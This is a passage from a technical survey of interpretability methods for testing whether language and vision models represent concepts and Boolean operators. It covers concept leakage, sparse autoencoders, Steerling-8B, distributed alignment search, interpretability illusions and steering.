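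One remedy is to compare the score with scores from shuffled data. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) pairs the inputs at random many times and finds the threshold τ that only a small share of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is now the observed similarity, and negative values are set to zero. With s = 0.50 and τ = 0.42, the calibrated score is only 0.14. If the analyst picked the best of several layers, they must also do so in each shuffle, because the best of many chance results is higher than a typical one. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) therefore repeats the choice of layer in every shuffle.

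### Replacing the embedding with its concept part

The next test is to rebuild each embedding from its concept scores and measure what is missing. If all 4,096 directions had equal variance, 20 of them would keep 20/4,096 of the total variance, or about 0.5 per cent.

Real activations vary much more along some directions than along others. For example, if the variance of the i-th strongest direction were proportional to 1/i, the top 20 directions would hold 40 per cent of the variance, while 20 random directions would hold only 0.5 per cent on average. Twenty named concepts need not lie along the strongest directions, so their share should be compared with both the maximum and the random average. The result also depends on the dataset. In Marks's statements about cities, the presence of "not" lay along the direction of greatest variance, but it would explain much less of the variance in ordinary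 text.

Variance is a poor guide to which information the network uses, so analysts also put the rebuilt embedding back into the network and run the rest of it. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports three measures of the damage: the increase in the model's prediction loss, the KL divergence (how far the predicted probabilities move), and the share of the loss recovered compared with setting the embedding to zero.

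The third measure can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because a zero embedding is such a poor baseline. Suppose the loss is 3.0 with the original embedding, 10.0 with zeros and 3.7 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction recovers 90 per cent of the loss, but the loss is still 0.7 higher than with the original embedding, so the model typically gives the correct next token half as much probability as before.

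A sparse autoencoder can explain most of the variance in a layer's activations and still lose information the model uses. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) trained one with 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, and it explained 86.4 per cent of the variance. The remaining error changed the model's predictions about three times as much as random errors of the same size did.

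Claflin proposes that the lost part includes interactions between features. To capture them, Claflin added a component with products of pairs of feature strengths, which act as fuzzy ANDs. Training the products and an additional linear part together with the autoencoder reduced the excess change in the predictions by 51.9 per cent. The linear part without the products reduced it by 50.9 per cent, so missing ANDs seem to explain little of the error.

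A sparse autoencoder can explain most of the variance in its data while missing most of the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of them explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

A map to 20 concepts will nearly always fail this test on ordinary text, because a language model needs far more than 20 facts about its input. The test is fairer on a narrow task, where the 20 concepts are supposed to cover everything relevant.

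### Scores that carry more than their names

A map can also do too well on the first two tests. Suppose a network gives these scores for "young":

| Person | Score for "young" |
|---|---|
| young man | 0.9 |
| young woman | 0.8 |
| old man | 0.2 |
| old woman | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the score gives the correct answer about age every time, but its exact value also reveals the person's sex. Researchers call this leakage and study it mainly in concept-bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then use them to predict the final answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps it predict "male".

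A common measure is concept-to-label leakage. *CBM-Bench* (2026) computes it for each concept as

max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y)),

where ĉ is the predicted score, c is the true value and y is the final answer. I is the mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about y. If the final answer in the example is the person's sex, and men and women are equally common at each age, the true value of "young" reveals nothing about it and the score reveals everything. The leakage is then 1, although the concept's accuracy is perfect.

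*Measuring What Matters* (2026) trained four kinds of concept-bottleneck model once each. Leakage was 0.05 for the standard kind and 0.10 and 0.11 for two kinds that represent concepts more richly. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer directly from the image. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the model relies on its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such a bypass as a form of leakage. The estimates also depend on the method. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of its measure varied with the classifier used to estimate the information.

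*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) draws on the distinction between sufficiency and minimality. A representation is sufficient for a concept if it keeps everything about the concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. Probe accuracy tests only sufficiency. Leakage makes the distances and the reconstruction look better while making the concept names less accurate. Replacing scores with yes-or-no values removes the leak in the example, but it also removes the degrees of truth that fuzzy operators need.

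### Steerling-8B

Some language models have a concept map built in. The largest example in these studies is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it splits its final embedding h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for known concepts, which come from a fixed list of 33,732. The second part, û, is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model learned without labels. The remainder, ε, is the difference between the original embedding and the sum of the other two parts, so the map loses nothing as long as the remainder is included.

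The model's output step is linear, so its score for each possible token also splits exactly into three contributions. Madsen and colleagues add up the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs, and report the share from the two concept parts. They also measure how strongly the known and discovered parts depend on each other:

| Stage of training | Known and discovered concepts | Remainder | Dependence between known and discovered |
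|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 85.1% | 14.9% | 1.91 |
| Mid-training | 87.6% | 12.4% | 1.55 |
| Post-training | 89.3% | 10.7% | 2.86 |

Ignoring the signs of the contributions can hide the importance of the remainder. If the known concepts contribute +5 to a token's score, the discovered ones −4 and the remainder +1, the concepts account for 90 per cent of the total when signs are ignored. But with signs included the total is 2, and the remainder contributes half of it.

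The measure also pools known and discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction passes through concepts that people named in advance. Guide Labs names discovered concepts afterwards, from the tokens they promote. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports typical coherence scores of 0.20 to 0.30 for discovered concepts and 0.35 to 0.45 for known ones. The rise in dependence after post-training also makes it harder to assign credit to one part or the other.

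The evidence on how much the remainder matters is mixed. Guide Labs' announcement of its model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the remainder had only a small effect on several benchmarks. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) found that an earlier design with no remainder stayed close to ordinary models on benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without a remainder, it levelled off at 31 per cent on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense on which guessing gives 25 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the version with a remainder. They kept the remainder, although dropping it would have raised the concepts' share to 100 per cent by definition.

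To limit leakage, Steerling's developers sometimes replaced the predicted known concepts with the correct labels during training. The replacement rate fell from 100 to 50 per cent in pretraining and then to zero in mid-training. The finished model always uses its own scores, so leakage can occur again, and none of the four interpretability measures the developers report tests for it directly. An exact split also doesn't guarantee control. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpretability without actionability* that changing concepts related to medical hazards corrected Steerling's errors no better than changing random concepts.

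### Checking the laws on new combinations

The tests so far don't involve OR. To test the operators, an analyst can check whether they obey Boolean laws on pairs of concepts that played no part in building them. Idempotence and De Morgan's laws are natural choices, and a third is absorption:

A OR (A AND B) = A

For example, "animal, or an animal that flies" should mean the same as "animal". The table applies five rules to an input that scores 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B. The correct result is 0.6 in both columns.

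| Rule | A OR A | A OR (A AND B) |
|---|---|---|
| Max and min | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probabilistic sum and product | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Capped linear rule | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Conceptors, along a shared axis | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Average for both AND and OR | 0.60 | 0.63 |

All five satisfy De Morgan's laws. The last row is the most instructive, because CLIP's scores for two-concept queries are close to averages. Using the average for both operators makes AND and OR identical, yet it satisfies commutativity, idempotence, De Morgan's laws and even distributivity. Testing absorption reveals the problem, because the average violates that law.

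Even testing all the laws together can't show which operator is AND and which is OR. Every law has a dual, so swapping the two operators throughout leaves the full set of laws unchanged. Xiong's profile rule for meets and joins would pass this test even though it has the two the wrong way round. The analyst therefore also has to compare the output with the truth table on real inputs.

These inputs should come in equal numbers from all four rows of the table. If two independent concepts each appear in 1 per cent of inputs, a random sample may contain no input with both, which is the only case where OR and XOR differ.

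Small violations of a law can add up. Steerling's labels state that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not where, so its training combines the scores of the hidden tokens with the probabilistic sum:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) … (1 − kₙ)

If 150 hidden tokens each score 0.01, the passage scores 0.78, whereas the max would give 0.01. Training can compensate by pushing the scores for absent concepts almost to zero, but small token scores may still combine into a large passage score.

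Direct evidence on OR is scarce. Moreira and colleagues tested their subspaces on new combinations, but none of these contained OR, so the nested captions of Alshehri and colleagues come closest to such a test.

### Random directions, shuffled labels and untrained networks

Training a probe on shuffled labels measures how accurate it can be by fitting noise. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can typically fit any labels on up to 4,097 examples, so perfect accuracy on a training set of that size is not evidence that the embeddings encode the concept. On new examples, a probe trained on the real labels should have accuracy clearly above the range for probes trained on shuffled labels.

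Testing an untrained network shows which results come from the input and the architecture. Marks used a network with shuffled weights for the same purpose. Probes could still detect "not" in that network, so detecting it in a trained network is not evidence that training created a representation of it.

Random directions show what any map of the same kind would achieve. Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on real activations but fixed either the feature directions or the pattern of activity at random values. These should have done much worse than fully trained ones, yet they came close on all three tests:

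| Test | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's output through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A good score on any of these tests therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts.

### Right angles between nonsense categories

Park, Choe and colleagues claimed that the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector, and that the values of a category form a polytope. This claim led to the best-known dispute over missing controls. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reran their code on emotions and on five nonsense categories, including one that begins with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and the plots showed similar right angles and polytopes. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry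 in Large Language Models*, a fuller version of the critique, found these patterns even in random, untrained word vectors.

The critique attributes the right angles partly to whitening, a step that rescales the word vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. If the space has at least as many dimensions as there are words, whitening can make all the words perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy then fits the theory. For example, let the letters a, b and c have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and call all three "bleggs". The average blegg is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the step from it to the letter a is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The dot product of these two vectors is 0, just as for "animal" and the step to "mammal". (The critique uses the sum of the letters instead of the average, which doesn't give this right angle.)

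Gemma has many more words than dimensions (2,048), so its word vectors can't all be perpendicular. But two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

One of the original paper's authors replied in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, pointing out that the critics hadn't estimated a vector for joy in their plot. With such a vector, the cosine between "sadness" and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, whereas the hierarchy predicts 0. Two unrelated, perpendicular vectors of equal length would give 0.71. This is an important point in the paper's favour, because chance makes unrelated concepts perpendicular to each other but doesn't make a concept perpendicular to the difference between itself and another concept.

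The author agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and a new version of the paper added several. One baseline shuffled the vectors among the words, so that a "child" category might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its "parent" the same words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The right angles remained because the parent included all the child's words. When the researchers then estimated the two categories' vectors from separate parts of the data, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled words but not for the unshuffled ones, which suggests that the right angles in the original data reflect meaning.

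The defence of the polytopes was weaker. The author said that the main contribution was to give concept vectors a definite length, from which the polytopes follow, and acknowledged that real words are somewhat scattered around the corners. A commenter who drew words at random from Gemma's vocabulary also got polytopes, though they were smaller than the ones for animals. The existence of a polytope therefore isn't evidence of a real category, although its size compared with such a control might be.

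The published critique still calls both results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". This seems right for the polytopes but too strong for the hierarchy, given the test with separate data. The critics are also still concerned about steering, because if joy and sadness are nearly perpendicular under this inner product, moving an embedding away from sadness does little to move it towards joy.

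## Testing whether the network uses the operator

An embedding can contain a concept that the network never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden neurons. The network maps a number x to the embedding (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second neuron plus the third, which equals x. A probe can read x perfectly from the first neuron, but the output doesn't depend on that neuron.

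The same problem occurs in large models. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, trained probes on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to tell whether a sentence was about a woman or a man. The probes failed to find the direction that the model uses to choose between words such as "her" and "his". The risk is greater for OR, because a probe can compute "A or B" itself from separate scores for A and B. To find out what the network uses, one has to change the embedding and observe the output.

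### Removing, adding and swapping

Three kinds of intervention change an embedding x at one layer, and the rest of the network then runs on the result. Here u is a unit vector, P is the projector onto a subspace, and s is the embedding of a second input.

| Intervention | New embedding |
|---|---|
| Ablation: remove a direction | x − (u·x)u |
| Steering: add a direction | x + αu |
| Interchange: swap in part of another input | x + P(s − x) |

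Ablation tests whether the network needs a direction by removing the embedding's component along it. If the answers don't change, the network may not use the direction, or it may also represent the concept elsewhere. If the answers get worse, the cause may be that the altered embedding is unlike any the network normally produces. Analysts therefore often set the component to its average instead of zero, and compare the effect with that of ablating random directions.

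Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but even a direction the network normally leaves inactive may do this. The interchange (activation patching) is a more specific test because each pair of inputs has a particular predicted answer. It also uses only values that the swapped part takes on real inputs, though combining them with the rest of x may still be unnatural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies this problem.

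### A swap for OR

Suppose a network outputs "yes" for a dog, an aeroplane and a sparrow and "no" for a brick, and we suspect that one part of its embedding encodes "animal or flies". To test this, we run the network on one input, the base, and replace that part of the embedding with the same part from another run, the source. If we are right, the network should now give the source's original output in all 16 combinations of base and source. Copying the part from the dog or the aeroplane into the brick should change "no" to "yes", even though the dog qualifies because it is an animal and the aeroplane because it flies. Copying it from the brick into any of the others should change "yes" to "no", and copying it between the dog and the aeroplane should leave the output unchanged.

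Now suppose that the layer actually stores the two scores a and b separately, and that a later layer answers "yes" if a + b is above 0.5. The test then gives these results:

| Part copied | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| nothing | 10 |
| a only | 12 |
| both a and b | 16 |
| the sum a + b | 16 |

Copying only *a* fails, for instance, when the source is the aeroplane and the base is the brick. It gives 12 correct answers, only slightly more than the 10 from copying nothing, so most test pairs should be ones where the answer has to change.

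The last two rows pass although this layer hasn't computed the OR yet. A perfect result shows that the part determines the answer, but the part may hold only the inputs to the OR. If a second swap, using a smaller piece of the part, copies "animal" alone, then the part contains more than the OR. Copying the sum from a dog into a sparrow would change the answer to "is it an animal that flies?" even though the OR is the same for both, so the sum also contains more than the OR.

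### Distributed alignment search

In a real network, the analyst doesn't know which subspace to swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learn it with distributed alignment search (DAS). The analyst first writes down an algorithm with an inner variable, such as V = A OR B, and chooses a layer and a number of dimensions k. DAS then learns a rotation R of the embedding:

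1. Rotate the embeddings of the base and the source.
2. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source.
3. Rotate back and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust R so that the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer when V takes its value from the source.

The network's weights stay fixed. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns k.

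Geiger and colleagues use a network that computes AND to explain why a rotation is needed. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs A and B rotated by 20 degrees, and the network answers "yes" if the sum of the neurons' values is above 1.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes the network compute OR. The dog, with A = 1 and B = 0, has hidden values of 0.94 and 0.34. If the first neuron held A, copying the brick's value of 0 into it would make both concepts false, and the answer should become "no". But the second neuron still holds 0.34, which is above the threshold, so the answer remains "yes". Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees recovers A and B exactly, and every swap of these coordinates then gives the correct answer.

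The main experiment used a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether the objects are equal within both pairs or within neither, which is the negation of an XOR. In the 16-neuron first layer, DAS searched for one subspace for "the first pair is equal" and another for "the second pair is equal". Accuracy was 0.88 with one dimension per subspace, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight, compared with 0.73 for the best assignment of whole neurons. These are the best of three runs, measured on the swaps used for training.

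Geiger and colleagues then tested whether the subspaces represented equality or only stored the objects being compared. They learned a second rotation inside the subspace for the first pair, to look for a part that encoded the identity of the first object. Accuracy was about 0.51, close to chance, so the network seems to have computed the equality itself. In the language model BERT, one subspace seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car", with an accuracy of 1.00. But part of that subspace encoded the identity of a single word with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98, so the subspace was storing the two words rather than the relation between them. A subspace that seems to represent OR needs the same test, because it might only store the two inputs.

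### A direction that worked in swaps but not in later tests

Fabien's method for finding a gender direction, Causal Direction Extraction, resembles DAS with a single dimension. It takes pairs of sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", and learns a direction along which swapping the two sentences' activations makes GPT-J's predictions for one match those for the other. The direction was learned only from English sentences, but it also worked on harder sentences and on French ones. In the original tests, removing it reduced the difference between the model's predictions for the two genders more than removing directions found by other methods did.

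Fabien later added a note to the post on the Alignment Forum, expressing less confidence in the technique after two further experiments. The technique worked much less well on ordinary web text with the pronouns and names swapped, although removing the difference in means still worked reasonably well there. Removing the gender direction also failed to reduce bias consistently on gender-bias benchmarks. The first result suggests that the technique depended on carefully matched sentences. The second is harder to interpret, because a model could use the direction to choose pronouns but produce biased answers through a different mechanism.

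### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues argue that a learned subspace can pass the swap test by creating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their example is a three-neuron network that embeds an input x as (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second neuron plus the third. The second neuron is normally 0, so only the third carries x to the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, changes the base embedding from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source's output, although the third neuron hasn't changed.

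This direction combines two neurons, neither of which affects the output on its own. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and the second is connected but dormant (0 on every input). The swap reads the difference between the inputs from the first neuron and writes half of it into the second.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go shopping, John hands something to someone, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Mary". The researchers used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, and measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the preference reverses on average.

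| Part swapped | Inside a feed-forward layer | Running embedding after that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the feed-forward layer, the learned direction has a large effect even though swapping the whole layer does not produce the intended change. Most of that effect also depends on a part of the direction that does not change the layer's output. Both warning signs are weaker in the running embedding, which each layer adds to, and Makelov and colleagues accept the direction found there as genuine.

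Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for disconnected parts also rejects genuine pathways. When they remove the disconnected part from the third neuron's direction in the three-neuron network, the swap changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the supposedly illusory direction, so the genuine one looks worse. If we instead scale what remains to length 1, both directions give 5, so neither version of the test can tell the two directions apart. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions. But they argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components.

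Wu and colleagues also note that the learned direction in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with about 75 per cent for the one in the running embedding. They regard this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already answered that several components can share a task, so a component that shifts the model's preference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is more convincing. Each direction was learned from a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so success was easy to achieve and tells us little.

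The most useful test in this dispute is to compare the learned subspace with a swap of the whole embedding. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why a part can have more effect than the whole. Let Δ be the source's embedding minus the base's, and let w measure how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. For small changes, swapping the whole embedding changes the output by w·Δ, while swapping along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

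(d·Δ)(d·w).

The swap measures the difference between the two embeddings along d and moves the embedding along d by that amount, so it can change a coordinate on which the two inputs don't differ. In the three-neuron network, Δ is (4, 0, 4) and w is (0, 2, 1). Swapping the whole embedding changes the output by 4, but swapping along the most effective single direction changes it by about 8.3. The effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole swap, so the other parts must change the output by about −4.3.

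Training for a large effect favours such directions. Across six language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS with its usual objective had a significantly larger effect than the whole swap at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output although the whole swap had no significant positive effect, even when combined with one other part of the same layer. At the last embedding before the output, DAS with the usual objective typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of changing the whole input. When they trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input instead, it typically came within 3 per cent of that effect.

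For OR, we should therefore first copy the dog's whole embedding into the brick's run at the chosen layer and position. If the answer stays "no", but copying only a learned subspace changes it to "yes", that change is poor evidence that the network uses an OR there.

### Why the map has to be restricted

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of a match between a network and an algorithm allows any reversible map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any reversible map is allowed, almost any network can be matched with almost any algorithm for the task it solves, so a match is not evidence that the network uses the algorithm. The main assumptions are that different inputs always have different embeddings and that, at each layer, every possible answer has an embedding that produces it.

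The map can then act as a lookup table. It identifies each input from its embedding, assigns it whatever inner values the algorithm prescribes, and sends each swapped combination to an embedding that produces the required answer. A network that correctly answers "animal or flies" would match an algorithm that computes the OR early, one that computes it late, and one that uses only AND and NOT, so the test couldn't tell us which of these the network uses.

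The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the same task of completing a sentence with a name. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to 100 per cent only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training followed the model's own performance.

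Requiring the map to be linear makes the test informative again. A rotation applies the same transformation to every embedding, so it can't move each one independently. The variable then has to occupy the same flat subspace for every input. But this restriction assumes that the network stores the variable linearly, which the test can't establish. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a pretrained large language model storing such a variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do so. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear storage.

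Restricting the search to linear subspaces doesn't prevent false positives in a very wide layer. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks for the equality task. Accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The subspace should therefore be small, and an untrained network should fail the same test.

Testing on new inputs also reveals maps that act as lookup tables. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested maps on different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained network. On the trained network, non-linear maps still worked perfectly and linear ones fairly well. A non-linear map can therefore pass a meaningful test if it works on new names in the trained network and fails in the untrained one.

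### Steering with combined concepts

Swaps test an OR that may already exist in the network. Developers may also want to impose a combination, for example to make a model write about dogs or wolves. Adding either concept's vector is enough for this, whereas adding both gives AND, as in the example where the brick became a sparrow.

Steering with conceptors instead multiplies the embedding by a matrix for the combined concept. Suppose the conceptor for A has the value 0.8 along some direction and the one for B has 0.1. Their OR is 0.80 and their AND is 0.10, so multiplying by the OR keeps what either concept uses, while multiplying by the AND keeps only what they share. But multiplication can only shrink components the embedding already has, so it can't turn the brick, which is at the origin, into an animal or a flying thing. It also leaves mixtures of the two concepts in place.

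A developer can also use OR as a condition for steering, for example by adding a refusal vector when the probe score for "asks about weapons" or "asks about malware" is above its threshold. If each probe wrongly fires on 1 per cent of ordinary requests, the rule wrongly fires on 1 to 2 per cent. The developer's code computes the OR, so a successful rule is evidence that the two probes and the refusal vector work, but not that the network itself computes an OR.

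Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether two sets of sparse-autoencoder features can work together. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered questions about coloured shapes on a grid. One set contained features that are more active on a particular type of reasoning task, and the other contained features that distinguish complex reasoning from plain captioning. Zhou changed the strengths of these features in layer 21, at the positions of the image, using 600 test questions in each of five runs:

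| Features changed | Scale | Change in accuracy | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 2.0 | +0.37 points | 11.4% |
| Union of both sets | 0.5 | −1.71 points | 14.9% |

The pattern was similar on four other datasets, and the union also lowered accuracy in three other models. As a control, Zhou shuffled which features belonged to the union. On the training questions, the shuffled union lowered accuracy by 0.67 percentage points and the real union by 1.67, though both changed the same share of answers. So it seems to matter which features are in the union, but the difference is only one percentage point. Zhou attributes the failure to interference, because the average vectors of the two sets point in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.33).

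The different scales make this explanation doubtful. Zhou chose the scales so that both interventions changed the embedding by the same amount. But under the paper's formula, each feature changes by (scale − 1) times its strength, so a scale of 2 doubles the features and a scale of 0.5 halves them. Weakening useful features should lower accuracy even if the two sets combine perfectly.

The formula may not describe what the code did. Under the formula, a scale of 1 would leave the embedding unchanged, but in a test on layer 10 it lowered accuracy by 16 points, so it is unclear whether the union experiment strengthened or weakened the features. Even if it strengthened them, the experiment would test whether the model can use both sets of features at once, which is closer to AND than to OR.
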